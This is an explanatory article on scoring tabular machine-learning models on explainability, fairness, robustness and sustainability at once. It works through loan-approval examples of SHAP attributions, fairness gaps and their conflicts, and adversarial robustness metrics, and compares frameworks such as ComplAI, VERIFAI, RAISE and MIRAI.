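# Scoring AI models on explainability, fairness, robustness and sustainability together

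## What is a responsibility profile, and why are models scored on several dimensions at once?

A responsibility profile is a set of scores that describes how a machine-learning model does on properties other than accuracy. The usual properties are explainability, fairness, robustness and sustainability, and some evaluators add privacy. Most frameworks that produce these profiles evaluate tabular models, which predict from rows and columns of data such as loan applications or patient records. Some evaluators also average the scores into one number, under names such as Responsibility Score or Trust Factor.

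A bank might use a model that reads a loan application and returns "approve" or "reject". The model is explainable to the degree that a loan officer can trace a rejection to the applicant's income, debts or credit history. It is fair to the degree that it treats groups of applicants, such as men and women, alike. Gender is then the sensitive attribute, meaning the personal characteristic that divides the groups. The model is robust if its decisions remain reliable despite typing errors, deliberate tampering and changes in who applies. It is sustainable if training and running it use little computing power and energy and emit little carbon.

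Each of these broad properties is a dimension. Evaluators can't measure a dimension directly, so they choose several specific measurements for it, called metrics. Suppose model A approves 70% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 0.30. Suppose it also rejects 10% of the men who would have repaid and 60% of the women who would have repaid, a gap of 0.50. Smaller gaps are better, so the evaluator subtracts each from 1 and gets 0.70 and 0.50. Rescaling a metric to run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best value, is called normalisation. Model A's dimension score for fairness is the average of 0.70 and 0.50, which is 0.60. The four dimension scores, listed separately, form the responsibility profile. The aggregate score is one number computed from all four, usually their average.

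| | Explainability | Fairness | Robustness | Sustainability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The two models have the same aggregate score but opposite profiles. Model A gives clear reasons and resists tampering, but it rejects most of the women who would have repaid. Model B treats men and women nearly alike and takes few resources to run, but its reasons are unclear and a falsified application may get through. In the aggregate score, A's good explanations offset its treatment of women, an effect called compensation.

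The tie also depends on which dimensions and weights the bank chose before it measured anything. A weight is a dimension's share of the aggregate score, and here each is 0.25. If the bank gives fairness 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, B scores higher, 0.78 to 0.72. If it leaves out sustainability, A scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70.

### Equal accuracy, unequal models

A bank needs profiles because models with similar accuracy can differ in other respects. The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that one dataset usually admits many models that predict about equally well while relying on different features. Researchers call the set of such models the Rashomon set. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define it with a tolerance ε, typically a 1–3% drop in accuracy. In the simplest version, the set contains every model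 f with L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε, where L(f) is the error of f on the data and f̂ is the model with the lowest error. Hsu and colleagues point out that trying out settings, changing the random seed or restricting the features already produces many of these models, so a bank need not search for them separately.

The bank's choice among equally accurate models matters to its applicants because two such models can make opposite predictions for the same person, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) asked how much a company gains by searching the set of equally accurate models for a fair one instead of taking whichever comes up. They found that a model drawn at random is much less fair than the fairest one available. However, for N records their set allows all 2^N ways of answering yes or no, including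 many that no training procedure would produce, so a real bank may not be able to obtain the fairest model.

These differences also appear in ordinary model comparisons. In *ComplAI*, De, Panchanan and Gudipudi (2022) compared a boosted-tree model with a support vector machine in a lung-cancer test. Both scored 87.18 out of 100 for performance, but the boosted-tree model scored 74.68 for explainability and the support vector machine scored 56.35. In *RAISE*, Nguyen and Do (2025) trained three neural networks on German credit records until the networks' F1 scores, a common measure of predictive performance, were between 0.768 and 0.772. Their sustainability scores ranged from 0.248 to 0.986.

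With all this variety, the set may contain a model with whatever property the bank wants. *The Rashomon Set Has It All* examines this possibility for small decision trees, where researchers can list the whole set. Hsu and colleagues point to evidence that the set contains individual trees as good on a given criterion as trees trained specially for it. But that evidence covers one property at a time. The fair tree and the robust tree may be different trees, so somebody has to score each tree on both properties to find out whether any tree has both.

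### One toolkit per property

For years the software did not encourage scoring these properties together. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and Fairlearn compute gaps between groups. Quantus tests the quality of explanations. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox attacks a model to measure how far its accuracy falls, and carbon calculators such as the Lacoste score convert power use into emissions. Nguyen and Do argue that these tools matured in isolation. As an example of the harm, they note that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a biased model. A bank that ran only the explanation tests would give such a model a good mark. As late as May 2026, *Multi-Dimensional Model Integrity and Responsibility Assessment Index and Scoring Framework* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) described evaluation as fragmented, with separate metrics and toolchains for each property.

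Lists of principles had meanwhile grouped these properties together. Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing*, cite the seven requirements in the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, along with UNESCO's recommendation and the OECD's principles. Banks, too, face guidance covering several properties. In *A Comprehensive Sustainable Framework for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Pagliari, Hill and colleagues (2024), a team from JPMorgan and Imperial College London, point to British data-protection guidance on interpretability and privacy. They also read the Bank of England's rules on model risk as a reason to weigh interpretability and fairness when choosing a model. Such documents seldom include a measuring procedure. Nguyen and Do argue that the EU's AI Act defines what to achieve but not how to verify it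 numerically.

Improving one property of a model can also worsen another. Teixeira and colleagues found that reducing bias in a credit model did not always preserve its robustness. Even within fairness, one of their fixes cut the gap in approvals between age groups from 12.38% to 0.38% but raised the gap in error rates from 27.39% to 29.47%, which an auditor who tracked only approvals would have missed.

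### From ComplAI to MIRAI

De and colleagues credit CERTIFAI, a 2020 framework, with the first attempt to bring explainability, fairness and robustness together. Their own ComplAI keeps CERTIFAI's central tool, the counterfactual. A counterfactual is a version of the input, as close as possible to the original, for which the model gives a different answer. If a bank's model rejects an applicant who earns $5,000 a month but would accept the same applicant at $7,000, the second application is a counterfactual of the first.

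ComplAI derives most of its scores from counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that flip the model's decision. If changing one or two features is enough to flip it, the explanation is simple and the explainability score is high. If the nearest counterfactual is far from the original input, flipping the decision takes a large change and the robustness score is high. For fairness, the software compares people in one group with their nearest neighbours in another and counts how often the outcomes differ. A drift score tracks whether the same features still matter on later data, and predictive performance is the fifth component. The Trust Factor is the weighted sum of the scores the user selects.

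De and colleagues tried ComplAI on 983 loan applications. They trained a simple model, a logistic regression, on 615 of them and tested it on the other 368. Its precision, the share of approvals that were correct, was 88.46%. It scored 92.86% for explainability and 98.35% for average robustness. But it scored lower on disparate impact, which compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome. The score was 72.50% for gender and 49.80% for gender and marital status together, with unmarried women faring worst. They concluded that the bank could not deploy the model.

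They reached that conclusion from the separate scores, and the Trust Factor would have been a poor guide to it. In another of their tests, on medical-insurance data with added noise, the model with the lowest fairness score of the four (63.06) had the highest Trust Factor (88.28). As a safeguard, ComplAI has the product owner set a minimum score for each dimension before development starts. The software keeps any model that misses one of these thresholds out of production, so high scores on other dimensions cannot compensate for it.

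VERIFAI, which followed in 2023, computes a Responsibility Score as the equally weighted average of explainability, fairness, robustness to attack and privacy leakage. In *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice*, Göllner and Tropmann-Frick extended it from image classifiers to text and tabular models. Robustness varied widely across their three medical examples. The tabular model for heart disease scored 8 out of 10, while a text model for recommending medicines scored 2, with its accuracy falling from 92% to 16% under attacks that changed about a tenth of the words. The text model had no explainability score because the framework did not yet include metrics for one. The researchers say that computation alone cannot settle how responsible a system is, and they want the assessment to include human feedback.

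At AIES 2025, a conference on AI, ethics and society, Teixeira and colleagues presented a tool with a dashboard that covers fairness, explainability, robustness, transparency, bias, sustainability and legal compliance. Not everything on it is computed. Transparency is assessed with a checklist, and for explainability the team asked 36 people which of three kinds of explanation for a refused loan they understood best. The explanation using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features behind it, was the best understood.

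The robustness measure used by Teixeira and colleagues can make a weak model look robust. They divided each credit model's score on doctored applications by its score on real ones, using a scale on which 50 amounts to guessing. The decision tree ranked as the most robust model with a ratio of 77%, having fallen from 66 to 51, and the support vector machine as the least robust with 55%, having fallen from 96 to 53. Both were close to guessing on the doctored applications, and the tree's ratio was higher largely because it started with a lower score. The team acknowledges the problem and replies that nobody would pick so weak a model in the first place.

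RAISE (2025) combines explainability, fairness, robustness and sustainability into a score for tabular models that excludes predictive performance. MIRAI (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) adds privacy and gives each of the five dimensions a default weight of 0.2. SAFE, a parallel line of work in finance, includes accuracy. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) traces this work from four properties (sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability) to a single compliance score.

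### Which dimensions make the list

The list of dimensions differs from tool to tool. FPIG, a framework by Pagliari and colleagues, covers fairness, privacy, interpretability and greenhouse-gas emissions, but not robustness. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), written for hospitals, uses six dimensions and includes resistance to noisy data as a smaller measurement within them.

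| Framework | Dimensions | Privacy | Energy or carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplAI, De and colleagues | explainability, robustness, fairness, drift, performance | no | no |
| VERIFAI, Göllner and Tropmann-Frick | explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy | yes | no |
| FPIG, Pagliari and colleagues | fairness, privacy, interpretability, emissions | yes | yes |
| AIES 2025 tool, Teixeira and colleagues | fairness, explainability, robustness, transparency, bias, sustainability, legal compliance | no | named, but with no figure in the case studies |
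| RAISE, Nguyen and Do | explainability, fairness, robustness, sustainability | no | yes |
| MIRAI, Nguyen and colleagues | explainability, fairness, robustness, sustainability, privacy | yes | yes |
| *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* | generalisability, privacy, data-efficient learning, scalability, interpretability, fairness | yes | no |

Some of this variation is sensible. A hospital that handles identifiable records has more reason to care about privacy than a research group with anonymous ones, and the hospital framework lets the weights change accordingly. Some of it depends on what data is available. De and colleagues could give a fairness score on only one of the six datasets in their main comparison, because the other five recorded no sensitive attribute. Some of it also comes from using the same word differently. "Sustainability" in RAISE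 and MIRAI means computing cost and carbon. In ComplAI, "drift sustainability" means whether the same features continue to matter, which is unrelated to the environment. Pagliari and colleagues use "sustainability" to cover all the dimensions, including fairness and privacy. Scores with the same label from two tools may therefore measure unrelated things.

### Ranking by one number persists

Ranking by a single performance score is still normal elsewhere in machine learning. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) examines the benchmarks for machine-learning engineering agents, which are AI systems that build a predictive model on their own from raw data and a written request. The best known is OpenAI's MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, 14 of them medical. Each competition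 typically ranks entries by one score, and an agent succeeds if it places in the top tenth. Outsiders often could not add a fairness score afterwards. The skin-cancer task, for instance, has no record of patients' skin tone.

Richter and colleagues therefore built a skin-cancer test from images with skin-tone labels and ran two agents on it 28 times each. Half of the instructions only described the task or added a request to be fair towards skin tone. With those instructions, one of the agents, AIDE, never built a model that used the skin-tone column. When the instructions named specific remedies, all of AIDE's models applied one, but fairness did not improve, and predictions for patients with the darkest skin were often close to random. The agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence about what newer agents can do.

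## How are explainability and fairness turned into numbers?

An evaluator scores explainability by using software to explain a sample of the model's decisions, then grading those explanations with a set of tests. The evaluator can score fairness more directly, by counting decisions and errors in each group.

### Explaining a rejected loan with SHAP

Most explanations of tabular models are feature attributions, which give each input feature a share of the credit or blame for one prediction. A common method is SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). It is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, called the base value, and divides the difference between that and the prediction being explained among the features. The base value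 and the features' shares add up exactly to the prediction.

Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at least 60 points on this model:

score = 20 + 8 × monthly income in thousands of dollars − 0.5 × debt as a percentage of income + years of credit history

One applicant scores 37, and the bank rejects her. The bank's model is linear, so if the features are independent, each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between her value and the average. The table shows these contributions twice, first using the average of all applicants and then using the average of applicants who just pass.

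| | Applicant | All applicants | Contribution | Applicants who just pass | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $4,000 | $5,000 | −8 | $6,000 | −16 |
| Debt | 50% | 30% | −10 | 28% | −11 |
| Credit history | 10 years | 8 years | +2 | 8 years | +2 |
| Score | 37 | 53 | −16 in total | 62 | −25 in total |

The main reason for rejecting a loan applicant can be her debt when she is compared with all applicants, but her income when she is compared with those who just pass, even though the model is the same. American lenders face this choice of comparison group because the law requires them to state the principal reasons for a rejection. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the official guidance gives both comparisons as examples of how to pick the reasons.

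Most models are not linear, and then the order in which the features enter the calculation matters. Imagine a model that deducts 16 points only from people with both low income and high debt. If we start from an average applicant and lower the income first, nothing happens until we raise the debt, so debt gets all the blame. In the reverse order, income gets it. SHAP averages over all the orders and gives each feature −8. The general formula is

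φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is what feature i adds to S. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so the software usually estimates the contributions from a sample.

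### Four ways to grade an explanation

Nobody has a set of correct explanations to compare a model's explanations against, so *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) collects more than 30 metrics that check for properties a good explanation should have. It sorts the metrics into six families, and Nguyen and Do use four of the families in RAISE to grade SHAP explanations.

**Faithfulness** tests check whether the features with large contributions really move the prediction. For faithfulness correlation, the software picks random sets of features of a fixed size, replaces their values with baseline values such as averages, and records the change in the prediction. It then calculates, across the sets S,

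faithfulness = correlation between f(x) − f(x with S replaced) and the sum of φⱼ over the features j in S

If we replace the rejected applicant's features one at a time with the average across all applicants, the differences are −8, −10 and +2. These match the SHAP contributions, so the correlation is 1. An explanation that swapped the figures for income and credit history would have a correlation of −0.21.

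**Stability** tests change the input slightly and measure how far the explanation moves. Hedström and colleagues call this family robustness, but it concerns the explanation, whereas the robustness dimension concerns the model's decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, use the ratio

‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖ / ( |f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ )

where ε is the small change and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better. If the applicant earned $10 more a month, her score and her income contribution would both rise by 0.08, a ratio of about 1. But if the software estimated the contributions by sampling, and debt happened to come out at −7 the second time, the ratio would be above 37.

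**Randomisation** checks come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, all together or one layer at a time, and regenerates the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the model learned. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task and data. On redesigned image tasks, two explanation methods both passed, so the check gave no reason to prefer either.

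**Complexity** metrics reward explanations that concentrate on few features. A common one is the entropy of the contributions:

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ |φⱼ|

The applicant's shares are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.94. The lowest possible entropy is 0, when one feature has a share of 1, and the highest is the logarithm of the number of features, here ln 3 = 1.10. Dividing the entropy by its highest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.14, even though anyone can work out this model by hand. If the bank's data had 17 more columns that the model ignored, the highest value would be ln 20 and the score would be 0.69, but the applicant would still read the same three reasons.

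All of these tests score the explanation method and the model together, so a bank that replaces SHAP with another method can change its explainability score without touching the model. The data matters too. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, ran three explanation methods on 32 datasets with several types of model. They concluded that the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features seemed to be the main influences on explanation quality.

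The test's settings also affect the result. SHAP got a perfect 1 for faithfulness above because the test filled in the same averages that SHAP had used. If the test fills in the averages of applicants who just pass, the correlation falls to 0.91. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) raises a similar concern that some faithfulness metrics work so much like the explanation method that they mainly measure that similarity.

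### Do explainability metrics agree with each other?

Metrics in the same family often disagree. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how different faithfulness metrics rank explanation methods for models that read documents. One metric correlated with others at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two had no correlation with any of the rest.

Shanklin and colleagues explain why this happens. They rewrote eight faithfulness metrics in a common form and examined three closely. For each pair of those three, they found a case where the two metrics rank two explanations of the same decision in opposite order.

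Two of the three explainability measures are sufficiency, which tests whether the named features are enough to produce the decision, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether the decision changes without them. For example, a model might reject anyone with low income or high debt, and an applicant might have both. The explanation "low income" passes the sufficiency test because low income alone leads to rejection. It fails the comprehensiveness test because the model would still reject the applicant for high debt if their income were higher.

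Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither metric is wrong. A list of reasons can mean that the listed features were enough for the rejection, or that the rejection depended on them, and the evaluator has to choose the meaning that fits the use. A letter that named only income would mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change. Some choices remain open even in a specific setting. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed for rejection letters, and found that the legal setting justified only some of its choices.

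*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises evaluators to report several metrics and any disagreements among them. Averaging the metrics into a dimension score hides those disagreements. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean a model is half explainable. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that, without correct explanations to compare against, these metrics usually give only a rough ranking of methods.

### Do better scores help people understand?

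None of the four families involves a person. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more accurate explanations lead to better understanding. The researchers asked 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes. A highlight was meant to show which part of the curve had determined the decision, and the researchers shifted it so that it was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct.

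| Correctness of the explanation | Decisions predicted correctly (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The experiment was inconclusive about whether reducing the explanations' correctness from 100% to 85% mattered. Reducing it from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, so raising a faithfulness score within that range would not have meaningfully helped these users. Even with fully correct explanations, only 14 of 51 participants could name the pattern behind the decisions. The exact thresholds may not apply to lending, because a loan officer knows much more about income and debt than these participants knew about the curves.

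In a setting closer to a bank's, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 reviews of cases from credit, fraud and other risk data. The reviewers saw explanations from eight variants of SHAP, which differ in what they fill in for a missing feature. The variant that fills in zeros did best on a standard faithfulness metric, but the odds that a reviewer called its explanations clear were 43% below average. Across the study, none of the usual metrics was associated with higher clarity or confidence.

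No variant reliably made the reviewers more accurate either, though several made them more confident. With one variant, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 58% greater than with no explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely on a model more without making better decisions. They still recommend the metrics for debugging.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studied the kind of explanation that ComplAI uses and found only weak links between individual metrics and people's ratings. Combining metrics did not solve the problem, and predictions of the ratings often got worse as the researchers added more metrics.

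Asking people whether an explanation satisfies them is not a safe way to measure its quality. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that almost any explanation raises satisfaction, whatever its quality. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings tracked their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. The same problem weakens the survey by Teixeira and colleagues, who asked people which explanation of a refused loan they understood best. A stronger test gives people a task with a right answer, but few papers test explanations on people at all. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 128 with some form of human evaluation.

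### Two fairness gaps from one table

To measure fairness, the bank needs the model's decisions, the outcomes and a sensitive attribute such as sex. Suppose it tests the model on 100 men and 100 women and knows who would repay.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 (72 approved) | 60 (54 approved) |
| Would default | 20 (8 approved) | 40 (6 approved) |
| Approval rate | 80/100 = 0.80 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
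| True positive rate: share of repayers approved | 72/80 = 0.90 | 54/60 = 0.90 |
| False positive rate: share of defaulters approved | 8/20 = 0.40 | 6/40 = 0.15 |
| Precision: share of approved who repay | 72/80 = 0.90 | 54/60 = 0.90 |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines the demographic parity difference as the highest group rate minus the lowest:

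demographic parity difference = 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

Equalised odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, takes repayment into account. Among people who would repay, men and women must have the same chance of approval, and the same must hold among people who would default. The usual metric takes the larger of the two gaps:

equalised odds difference = max( |0.90 − 0.90|, |0.40 − 0.15| ) = 0.25

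A model can look fair on one of these metrics and unfair on the other. A model that predicted every repayment correctly would approve 80 men and 60 women. Its equalised odds difference would be 0, but its demographic parity difference would be 0.20. Whether that gap is unfair depends partly on why fewer women in the data would repay, which the table doesn't show.

### Why the fairness criteria conflict

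In the bank's table, an approval is equally reliable for both groups, since 90% of approved men and 90% of approved women repay. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this predictive parity. Yet men who would default are much likelier than such women to get a loan. Chouldechova's formula shows that this is unavoidable:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

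Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that would repay. Precision and the true positive rate are the same for men and women, so only the first factor, p/(1 − p), differs. It is 0.80/0.20 = 4 for men and 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 for women, which gives false positive rates of 0.40 and 0.15. As long as some approved applicants default, the bank cannot make precision and both error rates equal across groups with different base rates.

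Chouldechova addressed a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Both findings could be true because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. With that difference, ratings that were equally reliable for both groups had to produce some imbalance in the error rates.

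Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that output probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who receive a probability of 70%, 70% turn out to be positive cases.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who turn out to be positive cases receive the same average score in both groups.
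- **Balance for the negative class:** the same holds for people who turn out to be negative cases.

All three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even satisfying them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

The bank therefore has to choose which measure to equalise. It could keep precision equal, as in the table. It could equalise the error rates by approving ten more women who would default, which raises women's false positive rate to 0.40 but lowers their precision to 0.77. Or it could equalise approval rates by approving 20 more women. Only six of the women it rejected would repay, so at least 14 of the 20 would default. The table below assumes exactly 14 do.

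| Version of the model | Demographic parity difference | Equalised odds difference | Precision gap | Average of 1 − gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Equal error rates | 0.10 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Equal approval rates | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.92 |

A tool that averages the three criteria gives the last two versions the same score, although they apply different ideas of fairness. It also scores the second version higher than the first, even though they differ only by ten loans to women who will default. The perfect model would score only slightly higher, at 0.93. With these base rates, no model could close all three gaps and score 1.

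An average like this sets a trade-off between the conflicting criteria through its weights, even if nobody discussed them. RAISE averages six gaps, including those in precision, true positive rate and false positive rate, the three quantities in Chouldechova's formula. In its published results, the equalised odds gap always equals the larger of the two error-rate gaps, so the larger one counts twice. With the method in *Beyond incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), the user has to state the compromise explicitly by setting weights for three conflicting criteria. The method then adjusts the model's predictions towards that mix.

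### Faults in the metrics themselves

Individual fairness metrics can also be flawed. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) draw on their studies of recommender systems, which choose the products, jobs or papers a user sees. Several of the faults they found also affect models that approve loans.

Some metrics can be undefined because they divide by zero. For example, precision for women can't be calculated if a model rejects every woman. Other metrics nominally range from 0 to 1 but can't cover that whole range. If 0 is fairest but a metric can only vary between 0.3 and 0.6, a result of 0.5 looks moderate even though it is close to the worst possible.

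Other metrics give scores close to "fair" whatever the system does. A bank that approved 2% of men and 1% of women would have a demographic parity difference of only 0.01, or 0.99 when subtracted from 1. Fairlearn also defines a ratio version, the lowest approval rate divided by the highest, which would be 0.50 for this bank.

Rampisela and colleagues also found that some metrics duplicate one another, as the equalised odds gap does in RAISE, and that group metrics cannot replace individual ones. For example, the averages for men and women can be equal even when there are large differences among the women.

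Some of the faults are repairable. Rampisela and colleagues rewrote several formulas to prevent crashes and rescaled them so that 0 and 1 match the fairest and unfairest possible cases. According to *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), experiments confirmed that the corrections work, apart from isolated cases. For anyone designing a new metric, Rampisela and colleagues propose five questions, here in shortened form:

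1. Which inputs would cause an invalid calculation?
2. What is the metric's range, and how should people interpret it?
3. Which inputs produce the lowest and highest scores?
4. How sensitive is the metric to changes in the input?
5. Does it lead to the same conclusions as an existing metric?

The questions also expose problems in explainability metrics. The stability ratio has no fixed upper limit, so an evaluator rescaling it from 0 to 1 must choose a worst-case value. The highest possible entropy depends on the number of columns in the data, which is why 17 ignored columns could raise the bank's score from 0.14 to 0.69. Rampisela and colleagues call their list a bare minimum, and none of its five questions covers whether a better score makes any difference to the people affected.

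## How are robustness and sustainability turned into numbers?

Robustness can mean resistance to inputs that somebody has altered on purpose, such as a loan application with an inflated income, or stability when the data change by themselves, such as when a recession brings in poorer applicants. All three robustness metrics in RAISE test for deliberate alterations, while MIRAI averages one metric of each kind. Evaluators measure sustainability by estimating carbon emissions and counting the model's parameters and arithmetic operations.

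### Attacking a loan model

The bank's model from the previous section was 20 + 8 × monthly income in thousands − 0.5 × debt percentage + years of credit history, with 60 points needed for approval. Suppose an applicant earns $5,000 a month and has a debt percentage of 20 and 8 years of credit history. She scores 58, so the bank rejects her. Suppose also that she would default, so the rejection is correct.

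A standard attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), looks for a small change that makes the model wrong. It moves every feature by the same amount ε, each in the direction that increases the model's loss:

altered input = x + ε × sign(slope of the loss at x)

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. It is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.

Dollars and years are not comparable, so evaluators usually divide each feature by its standard deviation first. Suppose the standard deviations are $2,000 of income, 10 percentage points of debt and 4 years of history. Moving all three features by one standard deviation in the applicant's favour adds 16 + 5 + 4 = 25 points. She needs 2 points, so ε = 2/25 = 0.08 is enough. The altered application has an income of $5,160, debts of 19.2% and about four more months of credit history.

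The evaluator alters every test case this way and measures accuracy again. If accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, the accuracy gap is 0.15 and the normalised score is 0.85. RAISE uses this metric. FGSM doesn't work on decision trees because it needs slopes, and a tree's output jumps from one value to another. MIRAI, which compares trees as well as neural networks, uses HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's decisions. The attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it closer to the original while keeping the answer wrong.

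### The smallest change that flips a decision

An accuracy gap depends on the chosen ε. The applicant above would still be rejected at 0.07 but approved at 0.09. The CLEVER score instead estimates the smallest change that flips the decision:

CLEVER score = min( margin / steepest slope nearby, R )

The margin is the current answer's lead over the alternative, here 2 points. The slope is 25 points per standard deviation, and 2/25 gives 0.08 again. This is exact because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. In a neural network the slope varies, so the software samples batches of random points within a distance R of the input and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to those values to estimate the steepest slope overall. The algorithm in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) also caps the score at R, so the score can't be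 used to separate inputs that are safe only up to R from those that are safe well beyond it.

Measured slopes can make a model look more robust than it is, a problem known as gradient masking. If the bank rounded incomes to the nearest $500 before scoring, a tiny change in income would usually leave the score unchanged. The measured slope would be close to zero and the model would look robust, but an applicant could still gain 4 points by adding $250 to an income of $5,000. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) handles such steps by replacing them with a smooth approximation when calculating the slopes.

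The third metric in RAISE, loss sensitivity, measures how fast the loss changes as the input changes. A model can score well on the accuracy gap but badly on loss sensitivity, because its confidence in the right answer can fall sharply without changing its prediction. On German credit records, Nguyen and Do gave TabResNet, one of their three neural networks, 0.96 for its accuracy gap but 0 for loss sensitivity. Averaging these with a CLEVER score of 0.88 produced a robustness score of 0.61.

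### One model can score 13 or 83

A robustness result holds only for the attack and the size of change that the evaluator tried. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks on one boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions. The model was 99.3% accurate on the 1,000 unaltered records they used.

| Attack | Changes limited to valid table values? | Predictions that changed |
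|---|---|---|
| Zeroth Order Optimization | yes | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | yes | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump | yes | 42.9% |
| A2PM, designed for tables | yes | 89.2% |
| HopSkipJump | no | 81.8% |

An evaluator who had run only the first attack would have found no weakness. A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because a different attack may still succeed. The 89.2% also depends on the settings, which let A2PM change numbers by up to 20%.

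Silva and colleagues' tool, AURORA, combines such results into a score from 0 to 100. When they averaged over the attacks limited to valid values, the model scored 65, which the tool labels "robust". When they counted only the most effective attack for each goal, it scored 13, or "not robust". The average is a poor guide for a bank because a fraudster can choose the attack that works.

The published scores for German credit records also differ greatly between attacks:

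| Network | RAISE, FGSM | MIRAI, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, the simplest of the three | 0.95 | 0.565 |
| TabResNet | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Transformer | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The order is reversed, but the attack may not be the only reason. The two teams trained their networks separately, and the scores may not measure the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues describe the MIRAI metric as an accuracy gap, but their transformer was 73.5% accurate, so its score would be 0.265 even if the attack removed all of that accuracy. The published 0.20 must come from a different calculation or a different sample. The RAISE article gives no ε for its attack, so readers cannot tell whether 0.99 reflects a strong model or a tiny change to the inputs.

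### What is a small change in a table?

Attacks on images usually limit how far each pixel can move, because people don't notice slight changes in colour. A numerical limit works less well for tables. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, names three kinds of rule that an altered record has to respect:

- **Mutability:** some features cannot change. Adding eight months to an applicant's age may be a small change statistically, but her date of birth is fixed.
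- **Structure:** each column allows only certain values. Nobody has 2.4 children.
- **Dependencies between features:** columns must agree with one another. If an applicant's income rises and her debt payments stay the same, her debt as a percentage of income has to fall.

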